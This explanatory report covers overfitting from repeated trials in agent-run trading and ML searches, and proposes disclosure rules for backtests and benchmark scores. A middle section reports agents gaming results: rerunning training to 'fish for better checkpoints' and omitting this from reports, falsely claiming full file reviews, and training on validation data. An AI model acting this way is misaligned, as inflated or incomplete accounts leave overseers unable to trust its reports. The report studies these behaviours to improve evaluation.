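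The gate is also less strict in principle than its results suggest. A strategy that just clears the threshold has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.5, not 0.95. The agent's winner from the earlier study, with a ratio of 1.69 against a final threshold of 1.21, would have passed and then performed worse than investors expected. With independent trials and no real skill, the highest Sharpe ratio among a hundred exceeds its expected value about 43% of the time, so the gate should have accepted a strategy in roughly 16 of the 37 searches, but it did so in only one.

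One likely reason is trading costs. The threshold assumes that worthless strategies break even on average, but they lose money after costs, so fewer reach it. The other likely reason is that the trials were very similar. In a typical GPT-4.1 search, more than 60% of the strategies had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with an earlier strategy's. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was a little over 40%.

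A hundred trials contained only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another based on the average correlation. Neither is quite the effective number of trials, *N*, that the deflated Sharpe ratio needs. The best of a hundred different mixtures of seven independent return streams can have a higher Sharpe ratio by chance than the best of the seven streams alone, so setting *N* to 7 would probably correct too little, while setting it to 100 corrects too much.

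Gençay also tried stopping a search once the threshold had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. Those searches ended after 8 or 9 trials, at about a twelfth of the cost, and also produced no certified strategy. The rule is a sensible way to save money when there is no good strategy to find, but it would also have stopped a search at the eighth trial when the fiftieth would have found one.

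### Agents that improve machine-learning models

Research agents do much the same with machine-learning models. They change a model's code or settings, score it on a benchmark, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls a change a "false promotion" if the agent keeps it but it doesn't improve performance on new data.

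Ordinary corrections can handle the false promotions that come from picking the best of several changes or testing for many rounds, but not those that come from adaptive reuse. Their method, REUSE, limits what the agent learns and then counts every way the search could have gone:

1. In each round, the agent proposes up to *K* changes. It can use separate development data however it likes.
2. REUSE compares each changed model with the current one on the hidden test set. It looks only at questions that one model gets right and the other wrong, and calculates how likely the new model's lead would be if each of those questions were a coin flip.
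3. It tells the agent only which change it accepted, if any. The agent never sees a score.
4. To set the required p-value, it divides a fixed error budget among all the histories of accepted and rejected changes that could have led to this point.

If each round has K proposals and the agent has made *p* accepted changes before round *t*, the number of possible histories is the number of ways to choose *p* of the *t* − 1 earlier rounds, multiplied by K^p. With eight proposals per round and three accepted changes, there are about 660 million possible histories at round 200. For each history, the agent's next proposals are fixed without reference to the test questions, so an ordinary significance test is valid. The Ladder relies on the same kind of counting.

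The required improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of histories covered, so it grows slowly as that number rises. Suppose the total error budget is 5%, the test has 2,000 questions, and the two models disagree on a tenth of them. The smallest improvement REUSE can reliably detect is then about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.3 points at round 200 after three accepted changes. With 10,000 questions, the round-200 figure would be 2.8 points.

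Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task of predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a standard classifier in each of 200 rounds. They repeated each search 30 times and checked the results on 50,000 examples that no search had used. These are the results with 2,000 test examples:

| Rule for accepting a change | Real improvement in accuracy | False promotions | Amount by which the test set overstated the improvement |
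|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest score if it is a gain | 7.0 points | 75 of about 390 | 0.43 points |
| Require a p-value of 5% | 6.5 points | 4 of about 190 | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.4 points | 0 of about 40 | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 7.0 points | 0 of about 95 | 0.05 points |

The worst of the other methods made false promotions 20.7% of the time. REUSE made none and still reached about the same accuracy as the best other method. The Bonferroni correction also made none, even though it doesn't account for adaptive reuse, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary to prevent errors. REUSE reached much higher accuracy than Bonferroni, possibly because it allocates more of its error budget to the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

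In the first row of the table, the agent could test up to 1,600 changes on the same 2,000 examples. The row shows 75 false promotions, yet the test set overstated the final improvement by less than half a point out of seven. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points. Many of the false promotions must have been nearly harmless, and some may have been real improvements too small to detect even with 50,000 new examples.

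### Improvements that fit in a short prompt

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* offers an explanation for such small errors. A model can be fitted to the quirks of a test set only if information about them reaches it. If a few words can describe everything an agent learned from a long search, those words can't hold much information about individual test questions.

A counting argument again makes this precise. Suppose there are *M* possible descriptions, fixed before anyone sees the test set, and each leads to one model. With 95% probability, every model's test score is within √(ln(40M)/(2n)) of its true accuracy, where *n* is the number of test questions. This bound holds however the agent chose the description and however many trials it ran first. Limiting descriptions to a shorter length tightens the bound because it makes *M* smaller.

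To test the idea, the researchers gave Claude Opus agents eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modeling. In each task:

1. An "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred changes and saw the validation score each time.
2. Whenever the explorer set a new record, another agent summarized its method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh "reproducer" agent received only this summary, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

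The reproducer matched the explorer on 38 of 41 records. The summaries helped, because a reproducer with an empty prompt did only as well as the explorer's first attempt. For one language model, a 16-token summary was still enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for details such as the batch size.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best score so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw exact scores. This suggests that agents make little use of the detailed feedback that leaks the most information about a test set.

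The researchers also showed that the method can detect overfitting. They gave the explorers the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize the score at all costs. Some explorers trained their models on those examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on new data. In all 38 cases, the reproducers, working from 128-token summaries, failed to match the explorer. They failed in only 6 of the other 64. The researchers changed both the instructions and the access to data, so the experiment doesn't show what pressure to maximize the score would do alone.

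A match between the reproducer and the explorer can't rule out mild overfitting, because the reproducer only had to come within 5% of the explorer's result. For a model with 80% accuracy that is 4 points, many times larger than the errors Sun and colleagues measured. The mathematical guarantee is also very loose, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test questions, a 32-token summary guarantees only that the reproducer's score is within about 20 points of its true value. The direct comparison with new data is better evidence, and there the researchers found only small gaps between validation and holdout results.

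The language model behind an agent may also have seen the validation data during training, in which case a short summary could be enough to retrieve what it had memorized. The researchers think this is unlikely because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers failed with very short summaries. They still recommend repeating the test on data collected after the model's training.

### When agents write up their own results

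An agent's report about a benchmark can be unreliable even when the benchmark is reliable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two agents tried to invent a method for improving language models after their initial training. Epoch AI compared the agents' methods with a recent human method that they hadn't seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

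Neither agent came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its improvement after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't help. When the agents stopped making progress, both reran almost identical training runs and kept the better results. This is the same selection bias as reporting the best of several random seeds. Their records show that both recognized this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

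This was one task and two agents, but incomplete reports seem to be common. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of the files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted errors about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

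The testing software should therefore keep the trial ledger, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own count. The ledger also has to count reruns of the same method, because an agent that counted only new ideas would have left out the trials that inflated Epoch AI's results.

### Why some searches overfit and others don't

These studies seem to conflict on whether agents overfit. Agents searching for trading strategies found ones that had impressive backtests but failed on new data, while agents improving machine-learning models mostly produced real gains.

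Trading strategies can be described just as briefly. "Buy on the 11th business day and hold for four days", which won the search through 8,800 rules on random prices, is shorter than most of the 32-token summaries. By the bound on the best of *N* worthless trials, the winner of a search that size is expected to score at most about 4.3 standard errors too high, whether in finance or machine learning. That is less than 0.8 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy on a 50,000-question test, but an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.1 in a 1,000-day backtest. A short description protects against overfitting only when there is enough data to make a few standard errors unimportant.

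The amount of real improvement available also matters. The forest classifier could gain seven points, so half a point of luck made little difference. The trading agents may have had almost no real improvement to find, in which case nearly all of the winner's lead would be luck.

Some of the disagreement is only about what to measure. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, almost a fifth of the accepted changes were worthless under the simplest rule, but the final score was nearly right. That is fairly satisfactory for someone who wants to know how good the finished model is, but not for someone who wants to know which changes helped.

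Differences in data don't fully explain Epoch AI's result, because rerunning trials also inflated its agents' scores, whether or not the agents meant to cheat. In the short-summary experiments, the explorers began with simple starter code and could find plenty of real improvements, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong existing method and ran out of good ideas. Agents may start looking for lucky scores when real progress becomes difficult. If so, the reassuring results from the short-summary experiments would be a poor guide to benchmarks where the leading models are already close together. Researchers could check this by repeating those experiments with explorers that start from the best known model.

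## Rules for reporting backtests, and their use for benchmarks

A log of failed trials helps outsiders only if its owner publishes it. Finance researchers have written checklists and disclosure forms for backtests, and American regulators restrict how investment advisers may advertise them. Most of these rules could be adapted for benchmark scores, but few have been so far.

### A checklist for backtests

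In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) describe a strategy they found among thousands of combinations of letters in ticker symbols. It buys every New York Stock Exchange stock with S as the third letter of its symbol and bets against every stock with U there. In a backtest from 1963 to 2015, it had an alpha of nearly 6% a year and gained almost 50% in the financial crisis. It looked good on data up to 1988 and even better from 1989 on, so it would pass an ordinary out-of-sample test.

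If enough strategies are tested, luck can easily produce one with a t-statistic above 2 in both halves of the data. Out of 2,000 independent worthless strategies, about 45 would exceed 2 in the first half, and about one of those would do so again in the second.

Arnott and colleagues propose a checklist with seven headings. The right-hand column of this table suggests a version for benchmarks:

| Heading | A question about a backtest | A version for a benchmark score |
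|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Did the hypothesis exist before the research? | Did the developer expect this change to help before scoring it? |
| Multiple testing | Did the researchers track everything they tried? | Did the developer count every variant, seed and prompt? |
| Data | Did they choose exclusions and scaling in advance? | Did the developer fix the rules for dropping questions and reading answers in advance? |
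| Cross-validation | Did they revise the model after an out-of-sample test? | Did the developer revise the model after seeing test scores? |
| Model dynamics | Would the strategy survive a change in the market? | Would the score hold up on next year's tasks? |
| Complexity | Is this the simplest practicable version? | Does a simpler setup score nearly as well? |
| Research culture | Does the firm reward good research or winning results? | Do teams get credit for showing that a change didn't work? |

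The requirement to start with a hypothesis is the hardest rule to apply to machine learning. Finance researchers have so little data that they need economic theory to rule out strategies like the one based on ticker symbols. Arnott and colleagues describe a search through 2.1 million strategies in which 17 passed strict statistical and economic tests. One of the 17 took a company's new long-term debt, subtracted its redeemable preferred stock, and divided the result by its rental commitments four years ahead. They reject it because it has little or no economic basis. Machine-learning developers often find that a change works before anyone can explain why, and with enough new test questions they can confirm the result without a theory.

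The items on data are easy to apply to machine-learning benchmarks. Arnott and colleagues compare choosing how to prepare the data to trying an extra variable, so a researcher who tries ten ways of scaling the data and keeps the best has run ten trials. The same is true of a developer who tries ten prompts, or ten rules for extracting a model's answer from its text, and keeps the best.

The checklist is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm followed it. Arnott and colleagues say the investment industry rewards research that produces winning backtests, which gives researchers a reason to skip awkward questions. They want managers to reward good research instead and to expect most experiments to fail, which may be the most useful item on the list but is also the hardest to check.

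### Disclosing discarded results

In 2018 Frank Fabozzi and Marcos López de Prado published *Being Honest in Backtest Reporting*, a template for disclosing all the tests behind a strategy. The fund manager AQR distributes a paper that makes a similar case with a real example, using a researcher's discarded results to calculate a strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio.

The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* teaches students to report backtests with López de Prado's template. But investors have seldom received such reports. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2014 that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. CFA Institute (2016), summarizing a method for correcting Sharpe ratios, noted that its users have to assume a number of tests because they don't know the real one. Some recent studies do publish trial logs, but they are by academics, who don't have to sell the strategies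 afterward.

The fullest disclosure for a benchmark would be a table showing which questions each variant answered correctly. Outsiders could use it to calculate the number of trials, the spread of their scores and the correlations between them. But if the test is private, a developer who knows a model's answers could use the table to reconstruct much of the answer key. The host of a private test should therefore publish only the number of trials, the spread and the correlations.

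### Publishing the strategy first

A researcher can avoid much of the dispute over hidden trials by announcing a strategy before the test data exist. David Leinweber and Jacob Sisk used this approach, called "model sequestration", and Bailey and colleagues describe their use of it as a "meritorious exception" to normal academic practice.

The strategy bought or bet against a stock after a day of unusually positive or negative news, and held the position for 20 days unless it lost 5% or gained 20% first. LeCompte writes in *Watsonizing Financial Markets?* that Leinweber and Sisk developed it on data from 2003 to 2009. In the first nine months of 2010, it beat the S&P 500 by 11.5 percentage points after assumed trading costs. Bailey and colleagues describe a wait of only six months, so part of the test period may already have passed when Leinweber and Sisk announced the strategy.

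Nine months is a short test, so the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.15. The size of the strategy's lead also depends on which fund it is compared with. LeCompte points out that smaller companies seemed to drive the profits, and that a fund holding equal amounts of every S&P 500 company returned 8.1% in those months, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary S&P 500 fund. That difference of 4.6 percentage points is 40% of the strategy's lead.

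Announcing strategies in advance also fails if researchers report only the successes. If 20 people each announced a worthless strategy, independent of the others, and waited nine months, the best strategy would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.2. A public register would need to list the failures too.

This practice should work better in machine learning than in finance because new questions can be written in weeks, while new market data takes years to accumulate. A developer could freeze a model and publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that would change if anyone altered them. Someone else would then write the questions and run the test. Forecasting tournaments already come close to this, since nobody knows the answers when the models respond.

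The main obstacle is cost. The developer also has to keep the frozen version available, which companies that regularly update their models may not want to do. And new questions may differ in difficulty from the old ones, as happened with ImageNet, so the tester has to run rival models on them as well.

### The SEC's Marketing Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how investment advisers advertise. Its Marketing Rule, which it adopted in December 2020, covers "hypothetical performance", meaning results that no real portfolio of the adviser achieved. Backtests are one type. SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the document that explains the rule, sets three conditions for using such results in an advertisement:

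1. The adviser must have policies reasonably designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals.
2. The adviser must give the audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the results.
3. The adviser must also explain the risks and limitations of relying on them. For investors in private funds, an offer to explain promptly is enough.

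The first condition generally rules out advertising backtests to the public, because an adviser can't form reasonable expectations about the finances of a mass audience.

The SEC warned about backtest overfitting, saying that an adviser can change a strategy's parameters "until it can generate attractive results". As an example of a limitation to explain under the third condition, it described an adviser who had generated "dozens of other, varying performance results" under different assumptions.

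This comes close to requiring advisers to disclose the number of trials, but the SEC declined to prescribe any wording for backtests. An adviser might therefore disclose that it tried other assumptions without saying how many. With five years of data, the best of 30 independent worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 0.9, and the best of 30,000 has one of about 1.8. A client who reads only that the adviser tried alternatives can't tell whether it tried 30 or 30,000.

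The best-known enforcement cases concern who saw the results, and none of them depended on how many backtests the adviser had run. In September 2023, the SEC announced charges against nine advisers that had put hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required policies, and they agreed to pay a total of $850,000 (SEC, 2023). National Law Review lists five more that the SEC charged over the same practice, and Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Enforcement Proceedings Against Adviser for Alleged Marketing Rule Violation* (2024) describes another case from August 2024. These 15 firms make up less than 0.1% of the 15,555 advisers that the SEC counted in September 2023 (*Supporting Statement Rule 206(4)-1*).

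Enforcement then slowed. Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule* notes that most actions under the rule have involved hypothetical performance, but Stradley Ronon's *SEC Examinations Continues to Spotlight the Marketing Rule* found only one action of any kind between the change of administration and the SEC's December 2025 risk alert, which dealt with testimonials and ratings. In July, Nicodemus (2026) suggested in *By creating a new AI and exams position* that enforcement might be picking up again.

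The SEC's staff have also published answers to seven common questions about the rule, the latest two on January 15, 2026. Mayer Brown's *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs* (2026) lists their subjects. The two new answers cover which fees to deduct from advertised returns and whom advisers may pay for endorsements. None of the seven covers how many backtests an adviser tried.

In October 2026 the SEC approved similar conditions for brokers, who had faced a near-total ban on publishing projected returns. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that brokers must also keep records showing the source of any projection. They don't have to report how many projections they discarded.

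Limiting the audience makes little sense for benchmarks, since leaderboards exist to inform the public, but another part of the SEC's approach would transfer well. The SEC regards an advertisement as untrue if its results came from methods materially different from the ones it describes. An equivalent rule for benchmarks would stop a company from promoting a model with a score from a different version, as Meta did when it launched Llama 4. No regulator enforces such a rule specifically for benchmarks, but a leaderboard could make it a condition of entry.

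### Naming the testing software

The same strategy can get different results from different backtesting programs, or "engines", and even a full account of the trials leaves out this source of error. In March 2026, Yin and colleagues ran 15 strategies through five engines, using prices of 180 large American stocks from 2020 to 2024.

With no trading costs, the engines gave identical results. With costs, the largest gap between two engines was below 0.5% of total return for 12 of the strategies, but it reached 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month. On a $1 billion portfolio, that is about $37 million over five years, or roughly $7 million a year, not the $37 million a year that Yin and colleagues report. For each strategy, all the engines gave a Sharpe ratio of the same sign.

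Yin and colleagues excluded three other engines, one of which stopped after 62 of the 1,258 trading days and charged commissions twice. Backtrader, one of the five they kept, by default divides the entered commission rate by 100. A careless user could therefore get a much larger error than the comparison suggests.

Yin and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before comparing the engines, but they kept it in internal documents instead of a public register, so outsiders cannot check that the plan came first.

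A benchmark score also depends on the software that runs the test. For an AI agent, this program determines which tools the agent can use, how many steps it can take and what counts as a correct answer. Some programs have exposed the answers. Developers should report the program's version and settings, and ideally the score from a second program. Anyone who runs several programs and publishes only the highest score has run several trials. Reporting this takes little work, although a company may want to keep its agent software secret.

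### What machine-learning researchers report now

Authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist that covers error bars and computing power. They report whether the whole project used more computing power than the experiments in the paper. A large difference suggests that they ran trials they didn't report, but it doesn't show how many.

An ordinary error bar also assumes that the developer ran one trial. In the earlier example of 27 equally good, independent variants, the 95% interval for the top-scoring variant would run from roughly 75.3% to 82.5% on average and would miss the true accuracy of 75% more than half the time.

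The other common safeguards each leave a different gap:

| Practice | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on submissions | slows adaptive reuse | extra accounts, and trials on a private copy of the test |
| Private questions | blocks the most direct leaks | repeated scoring on the same questions |
| Regularly replaced questions | leakage and adaptive reuse | changes in difficulty, and luck on small tests |
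| Preregistration | choosing the analysis after seeing the results | studies that nobody publishes |
| Outside evaluators | errors and bias in the developer's own testing | variants the developer discarded earlier |

An outside evaluator can judge a model much better with new questions than by rerunning a public benchmark. If the developer picked the best of 27 variants on the public questions, an independent rerun of the winner on those questions will reproduce most of the luck in its score.

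Readers can't learn from any of these practices how many variants a developer scored. Arena plans to label heavily tested models "provisional", which would disclose the heavy testing but not the exact number of variants.

### Should trial counts be compulsory?

If reporting is voluntary, a developer who discloses 27 trials looks worse than a rival who discloses nothing. Requiring all developers to report their number of trials would remove this disadvantage among honest developers, but someone would first have to define what counts as a trial.

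One developer may save hundreds of versions of a model during training and score each one automatically, while another scores three very different models. If the saved versions are nearly identical, picking the best of them may inflate the reported score less than picking the best of the three, even though there are far more of them. A reasonable rule would require developers to report how many scores on the test questions a person saw or a program used to make a choice, and how correlated those scores were.

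Reporting the number of tests truthfully can still mislead readers. Arnott and colleagues give the example of a researcher with a list of 20 variables who finds that the first one works, stops, and claims to have run a single test. Even if the researcher applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of variables tested so far, the chance that at least one of 20 worthless variables passes is about 17%, not 5%. The researcher should correct for all 20 from the start, so a disclosure should include the planned number of tests.

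Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting the number of trials. The SEC requires a general description of an adviser's method, but not enough detail for a competitor to copy it, and the number of trials reveals much less than that description. The number could still give competitors an idea of a company's research budget. A range would hide some of this, but a range of 11 to 100 trials would be too vague for a small test, because the expected luck of the best independent trial rises from 1.6 standard errors for 11 trials to 2.5 for 100.

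A more serious objection is that outsiders can't verify the number. A written claim at least gives investigators something to compare with internal records. InvestmentNews' *SEC gives Navellier's firm 60 days to wind down, bars founder* (2026) describes an investment firm that marketed a strategy as having traded since 2001, although the strategy didn't exist until 2008. Internal emails later counted against the firm, and a court ruled against it in February 2020, but the SEC didn't bar its founder until September 2026. A benchmark score would no longer matter by the time such a case ended.

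Developers could also keep their official trial count low by experimenting on a different test. That would be good if the other test had different questions, because choosing a model on separate data doesn't bias its official score, but it would be cheating if the other test were a copy of the official one. A benchmark's host can count trials reliably only if it keeps the questions private and runs every test itself.

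Compulsory counts therefore seem worthwhile, but developers who can afford a fresh test should also run one. If the questions are new and the developer runs the test only once, readers can judge the result without trusting the count.

### A disclosure form

A form that covers these points can fit on one page. Here is one for an invented model, Tern 2, on an invented benchmark:

| What the developer reports | Answer for Tern 2 |
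|---|---|
| Model tested | the same version that customers use |
| Benchmark | 500 coding tasks, public since 2025 |
| Published score | 78.4%, with a standard error of 1.8 points; the closest rival scored 77.6% |
| Trials on these tasks | 24: eight variants with three prompts each |
| Scores of all trials | average 74.9%, standard deviation 1.6 points |
| Similarity of trials | correlation of about 0.6 between any two |
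| Plan for the search | the team set no limit, and stopped when a score passed 78% |
| Use of earlier scores | the team designed the last three variants after seeing the scores of the first five |
| Possible leakage | training data runs to June 2026; the team searched for exact copies of the tasks but not for paraphrases |
| Testing software | the benchmark's own program, version 1.4, default settings, no web access; 77.0% with a second program |
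| Fresh test | one run on 500 new tasks written after the team froze the model: 76.2%; the closest rival scored 76.8% |
| Who checked the count | nobody outside the company |

If all 24 trials were equally good, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high on average. Tern 2 therefore may not have overtaken its rival, even though its published score is higher.

That correction is probably too large, because the trials' scores vary more than luck would explain. Their standard deviation is 1.6 points, while luck alone would produce about 1.2 with a correlation of 0.6. The James–Stein formula, adjusted for this correlation, keeps 44% of the winner's lead over the average trial and gives an estimate of 76.4%.

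Even this could be too high, because the team used earlier scores to design later variants and stopped when it got a score it liked, and some of the tasks may have been in the training data. The fresh test avoids all three problems. Its tasks may be slightly harder or easier than the old ones, but the rival scored 0.6 points higher on the same tasks. That difference is well within the margin of error, so Tern 2's developer could fairly claim only that the two models are about equally good.
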